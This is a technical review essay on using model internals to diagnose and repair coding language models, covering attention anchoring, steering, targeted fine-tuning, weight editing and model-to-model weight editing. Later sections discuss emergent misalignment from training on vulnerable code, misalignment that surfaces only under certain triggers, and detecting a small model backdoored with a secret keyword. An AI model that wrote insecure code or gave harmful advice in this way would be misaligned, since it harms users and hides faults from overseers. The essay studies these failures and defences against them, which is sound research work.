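A program can be secure and well formed but still ignore part of the request. In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, Tian and Zhang (2024) attribute many such errors to "attention dilution". In five coding models, the share of last-layer attention on the user's prompt fell as the program grew longer. Programs that failed were also longer, with an average length of 622 compared with 390 for those that passed, and this difference held within each of three difficulty levels.

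Neither observation establishes the cause. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a 100-token prompt would get half of the attention after 100 tokens of code and a quarter after 300, even if the model had lost no information from the prompt. Longer programs may fail because the problems that need them are harder, and three difficulty levels only partly control for that.

The remedy leaves the attention heads alone. At each step the model runs twice, once on the full text and once with the chosen part of the prompt masked, and the method computes

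new score = masked score + ω × (full score − masked score)

for every possible next token. The number ω is the strength, and ω = 1 changes nothing. Suppose the prompt asks for uppercase vowels, and the full scores are 4.0 for `AEIOU` and 4.2 for `aeiou`. Masking the request lowers the first to 2.0 and leaves the second at 4.2. With ω = 1.25 the new scores are 4.5 and 4.2, so the model now writes the uppercase version. The method never reads or changes an activation inside the network.

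On HumanEval, pass@1 for the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder rose from 75.6% to 88.5%, above the 81.7% that the 33-billion-parameter version scored without help. The average gain over six models was about 7.4 points, but on LiveCodeBench it was 1.9 points.

These figures come from a setup that uses the method only after the first attempt has failed a test, so the method can't break a program that already works. Tian and Zhang also tested it without that safeguard, and the average gain on HumanEval fell to 4.7 points. When they used it on every problem and grouped the problems by prompt length, the average gain was 1.1 points for short prompts and 11.7 for long ones. Some scores fell, including a 3.6-point drop for the 6.7-billion-weight model on medium-length prompts. Tian and Zhang take the larger gain on long prompts as support for their diagnosis, but the models also started with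 much lower scores on those problems, which left more room to improve.

In Tian and Zhang's comparison, their method gained 7.7 points and took 9.8 seconds per task. Self-debugging, in which the model sees the error message and revises its code, gained 4.2 points and took 27.3 seconds. PASTA, which raises attention to the prompt inside selected heads, gained only 1.2 points. These results seem to support the method more than the explanation that lost attention causes the errors. If lost attention were the main cause, restoring it directly should have helped more, although Tian and Zhang argue that editing attention is brittle for other reasons. Emphasising only the words that programmers had marked as important also helped less than emphasising the whole description, with gains on HumanEval of 3.66 and 5.48 points respectively.

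### Whether narrow faults are easier to correct

These cases suggest that narrow faults can be corrected and general errors of reasoning can't. The easily corrected faults are alike in that nearly the same change fixes each instance, but the experiments only partly support the idea that each fault has a single cause. In Pythia, Rai and colleagues raised bracket accuracy to about 100% with either of two sets of four heads that had no head in common. The heads that Yan and Yao found were scattered across the network.

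Yan and Yao's labels for their training pairs fit this account. In about 71% of the deserialization pairs, the safe program differs mainly by replacing a dangerous function with a safe one, and steering eliminated the fault on the test tasks. For path traversal, 64% of the pairs had no clear type of fix, and a direction averaged over many different fixes may not correspond to any of them. Code injection is a partial exception, because most of its pairs are also replacements but the improvement was modest. Yan and Yao suggest that those replacements differed more from one another. With only five vulnerabilities, an explanation devised after seeing the results can fit by chance.

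The model must also already be able to produce the correct code. GPT-2 XL contained heads that favoured the correct brackets, and the unsteered Llama model wrote safe deserialization code about a third of the time. Tian and Zhang likewise expect their method to help with overlooked words but not with problems beyond the model's ability. A wrong algorithm probably fails both conditions, since each problem needs a different repair, which the model may be unable to produce. Still, none of these experiments tried to trace a wrong algorithm to its source, so the claim that reasoning errors resist correction is mostly a prediction. The nearest case Rai and colleagues tried was arithmetic, which is outside coding. Their method raised Pythia's multiplication accuracy from 14.41% to 34.66% and Llama 3 8B's from 74.08% to 80.08%.

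### Choosing the repair from the diagnosis

In *From Observation to Explanation*, doctoral researcher Musfiqur Rahman (2026) proposes a system that would diagnose each coding fault and choose a repair to match. It would first find the circuit and the token at which the fault arose. If the model invented an attribute (a field or method that an object doesn't have), the system would steer the circuit responsible. If the model failed to retrieve something from the context, the system would rewrite the prompt. Rahman would judge success by pass@k and by whether the repair acted on the circuit that caused the fault.

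All of that is still a plan, and the interpretability work has so far produced one preliminary result, in two models with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. When such a model chooses between names for the same library, such as `cv2` and `opencv`, patching in activations from a different context changes its choice. Rahman concludes that models choose wrong names because of how they retrieve information from context, not because they lack knowledge. The result shows that context affects the choice, but Rahman has not yet used it to repair any code.

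Completed work on coding failures shows how much such a system would have to cover. Seven models that solved 84–89% of synthetic class-writing tasks solved only 24–35% of 400 classes taken from real repositories. Three kinds of Python error made up 84% of the failures. One of them, `AttributeError`, often means that the model invented an attribute, and these failures might share a remedy. Another, `AssertionError`, means only that a check failed, which can happen after almost any mistake in logic.

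An experiment on a current large coding model could settle much of this. Qwen3-Coder-Next would be suitable because its weights are public and it is about ten times the size of the largest model that Rai and colleagues or Yan and Yao steered. Researchers would collect its failures on real repositories and have programmers sort them by the repair needed. The faults would range from invented attributes and unsafe calls to missed edge cases and wrong algorithms. Researchers would use half of the failures to identify the components behind each fault, and publish a prediction of which new prompts would trigger it. They would then steer those components while the model attempted the other half and a large set of tasks it already solves.

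The controls would include equally strong steering at random heads, an instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning on the same examples, and a static checker or test run followed by a second attempt. Each method would get the same computation and tuning effort, and the steering would have to turn on automatically when needed. The tests would also need more than the 51 programs that Yan and Yao had for most vulnerabilities, because reliably detecting a drop in a fault's rate from 10% to 5% takes roughly 430 programs in each condition.

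If the chosen heads worked better than random ones but worse than the checker, the diagnosis would be right but of little practical use. If they beat every control on invented attributes and unsafe calls but not on wrong algorithms, that would support the idea that the first two faults share a remedy that doesn't extend to the third. Reducing wrong algorithms too, without breaking tasks the model already solved, would refute that idea.

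## Choosing what to train or edit from what is found inside

Steering has to run every time a model writes code, so a developer would usually rather change the weights once. Localisation seems to show which weights to change by finding the components that hold some knowledge or cause some fault, so that developers can train or edit only those. But changing components that had nothing to do with the original behaviour may work just as well. Researchers therefore have to compare the chosen location with other locations, and with ordinary training that ignores location.

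### Neurons that serve one programming language

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for neurons that matter for only one of five programming languages. They studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A neuron can be very active on Python files without much effect on what the model writes, so their score multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient, which measures how much the model's error would change if the activation changed slightly:

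PLS(n, L) = average over programs s in language L of |aₙ(s)| × |gₙ(s)|.

Yin and colleagues ranked the neurons by score, which is activation times gradient, and kept the top 1%. An activation of 5 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.05, while an activation of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.2. A neuron counts as specific to its highest-scoring language if that score is at least 1.5 times its second-highest.

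To test the choice, they set 315 "Go" neurons in Llama to zero and measured pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts passes. The score fell from 34.8% to 4.3% on Go, but only from 46.3% to 44.5% on Python. Removing 315 random neurons left Go at 32.9%. An older method, based only on how often neurons are active, selected 1,260 neurons for Go, and removing them had little effect.

Other languages were less separate. Removing Llama's 4,656 "Python" neurons cut its Python score to 7.9% and its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, although the same experiment in Qwen hardly affected JavaScript. The random controls are also noisy. Removing 2,290 random neurons from Llama lowered its C++ score from 47.6% to 31.1%, while removing twice as many lowered it only to 36.6%.

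### Training only those neurons

An ablation can show that a model needs a neuron to write Go. It can't show that training the neuron is the best way to make the model write better Go. Yin and colleagues tested this against LoRA, the standard low-cost form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and learns a small correction,

W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are thin matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536. LoRA normally adds such corrections throughout the model, whatever the different parts do.

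In the neuron-guided version, Yin and colleagues say they froze all of Llama except the modules containing the target language's neurons. But the share of weights they report works out to about 8,192 per neuron, so they apparently updated only the neurons' own weights. The table gives pass@3 for three of the languages on MCEval, a multilingual benchmark.

| Language trained and tested | Before | LoRA | Chosen neurons |
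|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36% | 42% | 46% |
| C++ | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| JavaScript | 38% | 52% | 44% |

All the scores are even percentages, which suggests 50 problems per language. If so, training the chosen neurons beat LoRA by two problems on Python and one on C++, and lost by four on JavaScript. With 50 problems, chance alone moves a score by about seven percentage points either way, and the researchers trained with a single random seed. These scores therefore don't establish Yin and colleagues' conclusion that their method outperforms LoRA.

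Their other result is more promising. Training on one language often makes a model worse at others, and the average loss was 2.6% with the chosen neurons and 7.0% with LoRA. Part of the difference is probably because the method changes less of the model. For Go, it updated 0.03% of the weights, while LoRA updated 0.53%. The comparison is fairer for Python, where the shares were almost equal (0.48% and 0.53%). After training on Python, the model's score on Go fell from 48% to 38% with the chosen neurons and to 34% with LoRA, so the two methods differed by two problems. Yin and colleagues used random neurons as a control in the ablations but not in the fine-tuning, so we don't know whether training the same number of random neurons would have preserved the other languages equally well.

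### Layers that represent what a program does

Yin and colleagues also looked for layers that represent what a program does regardless of how it is written. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations were when they replaced a program's variable names with random strings, and when they compared versions of the same program in different languages. They also trained linear probes to predict each token's grammatical role, such as being part of a loop. In Llama's layers 8 to 15 and Qwen's layers 31 to 43, which they call concept layers, similarity was high and the probes were least accurate.

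The researchers first used the concept layers for clone detection, deciding whether two differently written programs do the same thing. They averaged a layer's activations over each program and called the pair clones if the two averages were similar enough. Llama's layer 9 reached an F1 of 0.823, compared with 0.684 when they asked the model directly. Qwen's layer 38 reached about 0.86, compared with 0.768. Scores peaked inside the concept layers in both models, so the analysis found good layers for this task. But the baseline was weak because both models were base versions, which aren't trained to follow instructions. The activation method also had the advantage of a threshold fitted to validation data. A model built to compare programs would be a fairer baseline.

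The second use was code summarisation, in which the model describes a function in English. Yin and colleagues trained Llama with LoRA on Python and Java, then on a smaller amount of Ruby, placing the corrections only in the concept layers and the layers above them. The resulting model scored 16.15 on Ruby using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. The score was 14.66 when they used the same two stages but spread the corrections more widely, and 14.80 when they trained directly on Ruby.

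This comparison does test the choice of layers. The chosen layers did better on Ruby, but the wider version did better on Go (19.08 against 18.23) and slightly better on PHP. When the researchers used only one stage of training and put corrections only in the concept layers, the model did worse than with ordinary LoRA in all six languages. Even if these layers represent what a program does, the model may need changes elsewhere to describe the program in words.

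### Replacing an outdated function

Libraries change after a model's training data ends. PyTorch, for example, has deprecated `torch.svd()` in favour of `torch.linalg.svd()`, but a model that learned from older code may keep suggesting the old function. The fault is specific and the correct answer is known, so a weight edit should suit it.

Locate-then-edit methods build on the work of Geva and colleagues, who described feed-forward layers as a memory. The vector k that reaches a layer's last matrix W acts as a key, and the vector Wk that the layer writes to the residual stream is the stored value. ROME, the best-known of these methods, uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the tokens for the Space Needle, so that the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then copy activations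 from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, to find which activations restore the answer and therefore carry the fact.

ROME then changes W so that the old key retrieves a new value v. Leaving out a correction that protects other stored items, the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the retrieved value changes by (v − Wk) times (k · q)/(k · k). If k is (1, 0), the value for (0, 1) stays the same, but the value for (0.5, 1) changes by half as much as the value for k. An edit meant for `torch.svd()` can therefore affect unrelated code that produces a similar key.

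In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested ten editing methods on three coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. They collected functions from GitHub and kept those where the model chose a deprecated call in all three attempts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B. The first three columns show how often the edited model called the new function on the prompt used for the edit, on a reworded version of that prompt, and on different code that needs the same function. The last column shows how often its other library calls stayed unchanged.

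| Method | Same prompt | Reworded | Different code | Other calls unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| MEMIT (ROME over several layers) | 6.5% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| GRACE (separate memory) | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 58.4% | 48.8% | 16.2% | 96.9% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
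| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| ReplaceAPI (no edit) | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

The four locate-then-edit methods failed almost completely. After editing, no model wrote the new function on more than 9.4% of the original prompts. Lin and colleagues think this is because a fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle" has a clear subject to serve as the key, whereas many different pieces of code can lead up to the same function call. They also chose which layers to edit from earlier benchmarks of English facts, without repeating the tracing on coding models. Editing other layers changed little in preliminary tests, but the experiment is still better evidence about this way of editing than about localisation.

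AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that makes larger changes in the layers that matter more, learned the new functions but damaged much else. So Lin and colleagues added a way to choose layers. They scored layer i by

Sᵢ = average over the layer's weights w of (∂loss/∂w)²,

where the loss is the model's error on the new function's name. Some layers scored highly for every function. AdaLoRA-L leaves these alone and edits the layers that score highly for the particular function. In all three models this reduced the damage to other calls and improved results on different code, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. On HumanEval, editing with AdaLoRA cut the models' pass@1 from 46.9%, 31.1% and 29.9% to 36.6%, 23.7% and 26.2%. With AdaLoRA-L each score moved by only 0.6 points, or one problem.

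Editing fewer layers would reduce damage whichever layers were chosen, and Lin and colleagues did not try random ones. In another test, however, they kept the number of edited layers fixed and varied how many of the shared layers were protected from editing. Protecting more shared layers reduced damage to other calls, so the choice of layers matters as well as the number. It also made the edits work less well on different code.

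The baseline, ReplaceAPI, leaves the model unchanged. It checks the output against a list of deprecated functions, swaps in the new name and has the model continue from there. It did much better than AdaLoRA-L on different code and left other calls almost untouched. Lin and colleagues argue that editing is better at getting the arguments right as well as the name. This was true on the prompts used for the edits, where AdaLoRA-L matched the whole correct line 63.9% of the time, against 22.8% for ReplaceAPI. On different code, however, ReplaceAPI matched the whole line slightly more often in all three models (22.8% against 21.4% for Qwen). The clearest advantage of editing is speed, because ReplaceAPI took about twice as long per completion.

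Of these scores, only the HumanEval results come from running the code. Lin and colleagues report that LoRA improved pass@1 by at most 6% on CodeUpdateArena, an earlier benchmark that also runs the code. Some of CodeUpdateArena's updates are invented, such as a `reverse` option for `numpy.argsort`. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) also uses invented replacements, including `math.square_root()`. A model may have already partly learned a real function but has never seen an invented one, so tests using real and invented functions could give different results.

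### Whether a fact's location shows where to edit it

The strongest challenge to using localisation to choose what to edit comes from outside coding. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They then edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result for that fact and layer.

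Tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's success rate was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also used four editing methods on tasks with more room for failure, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already knew. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in a task designed to copy its procedure, where the edited model had to give the right answer despite added noise. Even there, ignoring the tracing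 and editing an early or middle layer worked best.

Their explanation is that layers add to the residual stream one after another, so an edit in one place can override what other places contribute. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose layers 10, 11 and 12 each add 1 to the score for `torch.svd`. An edit that makes layer 6 add 5 to the score for `torch.linalg.svd` will outweigh their total of 3, even though layer 6 stored nothing about either function before the edit.

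A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that researchers found where the model stored the original information. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines this question. Rai and colleagues' work on brackets shows the same problem in code, since amplifying either of two entirely different sets of attention heads fixed the model's bracket errors.

Hase and colleagues studied short English facts and warn that other kinds of knowledge, larger models and other localisation methods may behave differently. The coding results give some reason to expect this. The heads that Yan and Yao chose by measured effect worked far better against cross-site scripting than those chosen by probe accuracy. A gradient score also helped Lin and colleagues avoid damage.

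Causal tracing shows which activations carry the information that produces the current answer, while a gradient shows how much a small change to a weight would affect that answer. The gradient is closer to what an editor needs to know, which may be why gradients look more useful here, though nobody has compared the two on the same edits to a coding model. Ordinary training already computes gradients, and using them to rank layers requires little understanding of what the layers do.

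### When insecure code changes the whole model

Fine-tuning on code can also damage a model's behaviour outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with vulnerable code that never mentioned the flaws. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting self-harm to someone who asked about everyday life. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to the test questions were misaligned, compared with about 50% of GPT-4.1's and 4.7% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's.

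Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. Using 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, they compared each feature's activity before and after the model was fine-tuned on bad data, and selected the 1,000 features that had risen most. They then steered the model with each of these in turn and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

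The strongest of the ten responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the toxic persona. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic-persona direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the training error, but it also makes the model more likely to say the other things that character would say. This resembles Goodfire's example of mathematics and pirate speech.

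Here a sparse autoencoder found something nobody had specified in advance, which is the use Nanda still recommends. The feature also gave an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples contained bad code, whereas the ordinary evaluation found even mild misalignment only when about 75% did. The team says sparse autoencoders helped it make progress faster than simpler methods did.

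It tested a much simpler fix, which was to retrain the fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code. This reduced the model's misalignment to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the malicious character was easier to remove than the coding fault.

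### Removing a direction during training

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop the character from strengthening in the first place. Researchers pick directions in the model's activations that seem to stand for the unwanted concept. They take them either from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They then remove those directions from each activation h at chosen layers while the model trains:

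h′ = h − VVᵀh.

The columns of V are the directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. With a single direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation h of (3, 1), the product Vᵀh is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction from the activation leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along that direction. While the directions are being removed, making the malicious character stronger doesn't help the model predict the training code, so training is unlikely to strengthen it. After training, the researchers stop removing the directions and use the model normally.

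Blocking a direction failed in Goodfire's pirate example because the training texts contained pirate speech. But a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by one of the method's inventors, argues that blocking a direction is easier when the model can fit the training data without the blocked trait. The block then only has to be harder to get around than that alternative is to learn. The post says the method "seems to somewhat work" and considers it fairly harmless for coding style, such as stopping a model from filling programs with unnecessary `try`-`except` statements. It is more cautious about repeatedly retraining a probe to keep up with a model that is learning to evade it.

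Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using PCA directions, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. A similar method also reduced misalignment using a single direction, which they calculated by subtracting average activations on harmless answers from those on misaligned ones. They describe this effect as specific to that direction. Yin and colleagues have no comparable evidence that their choice of neurons mattered in fine-tuning.

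Steering with the same direction can also increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on openly harmful medical advice and steered it away from the malicious character during training, the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering with random directions had no such effect. Steering away subtracts a fixed amount of the direction, whereas ablation removes whatever amount is present, so training may push the weights towards the character to compensate, which would be the reverse of preventative steering. Drake and Eberstadt's own explanation is that the character is a shortcut the model can do without when learning insecure code, but part of the solution when learning bad medical advice.

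The fine-tuning method also affects how much misalignment appears. In Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, produced 0.3% on the same data. A developer who used full fine-tuning might have had little misalignment to remove, although the same method has produced a lot of misalignment in other models.

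### Simpler ways to keep the training narrow

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction. The method needs no access to activations. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, it lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0% and raised their measure of code coherence from 65% to 87%.

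*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but notes that the wider misbehaviour can return when the training instruction is restored or reworded. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that several common fixes can likewise hide misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. Intervening on activations could in principle avoid tying the behaviour to a phrase, but researchers would have to test it with the same triggers before claiming so.

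*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventative steering with several methods that don't need a persona direction. It did not test Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning. It checked whether each method prevented broad misalignment and still let the model learn both the narrow task and harmless tasks. Preventative steering worked well against misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning, but it interfered with learning the narrow task and stopped the model from learning at all in some reinforcement learning. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original predictions prevented it from learning an unusual kind of arithmetic.

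Adding carefully chosen safe examples gave the best results overall. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues used models that they had deliberately made misaligned on other data. For each candidate example they calculated roughly

score = (misaligned models' error − aligned model's error) / aligned model's error.

Errors of 3 and 2 would give (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. A high score means that a misaligned model predicts the good answer poorly, so training on that answer should push against misalignment. The researchers also left out refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent. The method requires extra data and several extra training runs, but it uses only the models' predictions.

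For insecure code, a developer can also search the training set with a tool such as CodeQL and remove the vulnerable examples. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning is more attractive when the developer doesn't know which examples are bad or needs to keep them.

### A comparison at equal cost

For programming languages, researchers could compare training the neurons that Yin and colleagues' score selects with training random neurons from the same layers and training a LoRA correction. Every method would get the same examples, the same computation and the same number of weights to change. The computation used to find the neurons would count towards the total, so LoRA could use that amount for more training or for trying other settings. A second version of LoRA would also train on some examples from the other languages, which is the obvious way to prevent forgetting. Researchers would need about 2,400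 problems per method to reliably detect a four-point difference like the one in the Python result, or fewer if all methods attempt the same problems.

A similar test for library functions would compare four ways of choosing layers: causal tracing on the coding model itself, gradients, random selection, and using whichever layer works best on average. The edited models would then write complete programs with dozens of edits applied at once, because a real library update changes many functions. The baselines would be ReplaceAPI and a prompt containing the current documentation. If the layer that works best on average did as well as the layers chosen for each function, Hase and colleagues' result would hold for code. If gradients gave better results but tracing didn't, developers would have a useful way to choose layers without having learned where the model stores its knowledge.

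For insecure code, the experiment would compare Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which removes chosen directions, with removing random directions, inoculation prompting, training on chosen safe examples and training on a filtered set. It would test the models on ordinary questions, questions that contain possible triggers, and programming tasks checked for correctness and security. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning would justify the extra work only if it beat inoculation prompting on the trigger questions without doing more harm to the code.

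## Frontier models that edit other models' weights

In all of these experiments, people decided what to look for and which weights to change. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a blog post in which a language model makes both decisions. In weight-space programming, as they call it, a general-purpose language model reads, edits or writes another network's weights without gradient descent. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a written specification as taking the place of the optimiser.

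The post's best-known experiment was about mathematics, but it is relevant to coding models because the editing model seems to have found the cause of a fault inside another model and greatly improved that model by changing very few weights. Researchers have rarely done this for coding faults.

### Stopping a small model from looping

The faulty model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million weights. It reasons in writing before it answers, and on maths problems it often repeated the same passage until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. According to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 85 of the first 96 test answers ended this way. A response without a final answer usually scores zero, regardless of what the model had worked out.

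The editor was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The researchers gave it a Python environment where it could read, analyse and overwrite Qwen's weights. It could also run Qwen, without backpropagation, for up to 50 rounds on practice problems from the training sets of two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Thomas, in *Une IA modifie directement Qwen*, writes that the environment had no GPU, and the Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

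Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the feed-forward blocks of layers 15 and 19 wrote into the residual stream. It weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. A small push toward repetition could plausibly have a large effect, because one repetition makes the next more likely.

After the edit, the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%. Qwen's scores on two sets of maths problems rose, from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500 and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%. Astra had practised only on maths, so the IFEval result suggests that the fault was general.

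### A skill that was already there

For every 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen finished about 7 answers before the edit and 67 after it, while its correct answers rose from about 8 to 48. Correct answers outnumbered finished ones before the edit because a few of the answers that were cut off must already have contained the right result. About two-thirds of the 60 extra finished answers were correct. Weakening one direction in two layers can hardly have taught Qwen to solve that many problems, so it must have been able to solve them already.

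The MIT team checked this with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Astra could raise its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%, a gain of four or five problems. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a Russian account of the work, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove. The bracket errors that Rai and colleagues corrected were closer to the fault in Qwen, since the models already contained heads that favoured the right answer.

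The comparison used the same sampling settings before and after the edit, but changing those settings might have been a simpler fix. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke in which the gain shrinks sharply when the settings change. This is plausible, because more random sampling can get a model out of a loop, and so can a penalty on tokens it has already used. A developer would want to know how much the edit adds to Qwen under its best settings, which the headline figures don't measure.

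### Networks written like programs

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, started the day after the MIT post appeared and worked for three days. They repeated the experiments in which a model writes or reads a small network, but not the Qwen repair. The writing and reading experiments show how well a model such as Astra understands weights when it can't experiment.

For the writing test, Astra received the source code of Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle under a bouncing ball. It had to write, in a single reply and without tools, all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the game. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, while the MIT team had reported 517 for Astra and 25 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The trained network was probably a weak baseline, since other researchers have reported about 680 with better tuning. Astra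 wasn't reproducing a network it had seen, since its networks also averaged 515 on a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game that Goworek and colleagues invented.

These networks look very different from trained ones. In the network from the MIT post, only 815 weights are nonzero, and the units behave like on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues gave two language models a Breakout network built by Astra and let them analyse its weights but not run it. Each model translated the network into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Earlier models could write a good Breakout strategy in Python but couldn't turn it into weights. Claude Opus 5's program, for example, scored 580, but its network scored about 31. Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra designs a program and then compiles it into weights.

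That works badly when nobody can write the program. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 49.6% accuracy. A simple template method, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, scored 82.0%, and a trained network of the same shape scored 96.7%. Turning a vague request into working code is surely more like recognising digits than playing Breakout, so this result gives little reason to expect a model to write a coding skill into another model from scratch. Where a program does exist, developers can run it directly, and every model's Python programs outscored its networks.

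### Reading weights without running them

Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the MIT team's four trained game-playing networks, three times each. Both models named the right game every time, but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled. Much of the information that identifies the game is in the first layer, where each weight belongs to one square of the board and one kind of object. A person can therefore see where the paddle or the maze is in a simple heatmap. On three new games, Astra worked out the layout but mostly missed the rules. In Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found all nine holes but misread the action that whacks a mole as one to avoid.

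Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found something similar when Opus 5.5 read image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it found that the outputs fell into two groups, which are vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus still found the two groups, but it named the classes by the usual CIFAR-10 order, and every class pair it interpreted was wrong. It also mistook a nearly perfect classifier of satellite images for one trained on animal photographs. Most of these results came from single runs, and Ahmed did not test Astra or any edits.

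Language models are harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained small ones to write gibberish after a secret keyword, then asked Astra to pick the poisoned model from a pair by reading the weights alone. It succeeded in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned data was present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came at the end, which could be luck. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour. A developer whose coding model writes insecure queries needs that kind of detail. The Turing team warns that Opus and Astra wrote most of the study's code, and that nobody has independently reviewed it.

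### Repairs under tighter rules

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, built a benchmark of 42 tasks: 10 on reading weights, 13 on repairing a network, 5 on recognising impossible edits, 6 on writing networks from nothing and 8 on compressing a network without data. For each task they calculate

score = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1U) × (1 − 0.1C).

G is the gain on the task, which for a repair is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible. D is the drop on unrelated benchmarks, U measures the size of the edit, and C is the share of the computing budget used. Suppose a repair achieves 60% of the possible gain, lowers unrelated benchmarks by 10 percentage points, and has U and C at 0.5. Its score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.43. Damage to other abilities matters much more than the size of the edit. Qwen's rise on MATH-500 would give a G of about 0.44 if the best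 possible result were 100%, so even a very useful repair can have a middling score.

The benchmark limits trial and error. Editors have no access to the usual libraries for running models, and software records every forward pass. Marasini and colleagues also scramble the stored order of the weights, so editors can't rely on remembering where a known fault lies in a public model.

| Editor | Repair | Impossible edits | Writing networks |
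|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) | 0.260 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.492 | 0.829 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.381 | 0.500 | 0.569 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.300 | 0.491 | 0.369 |
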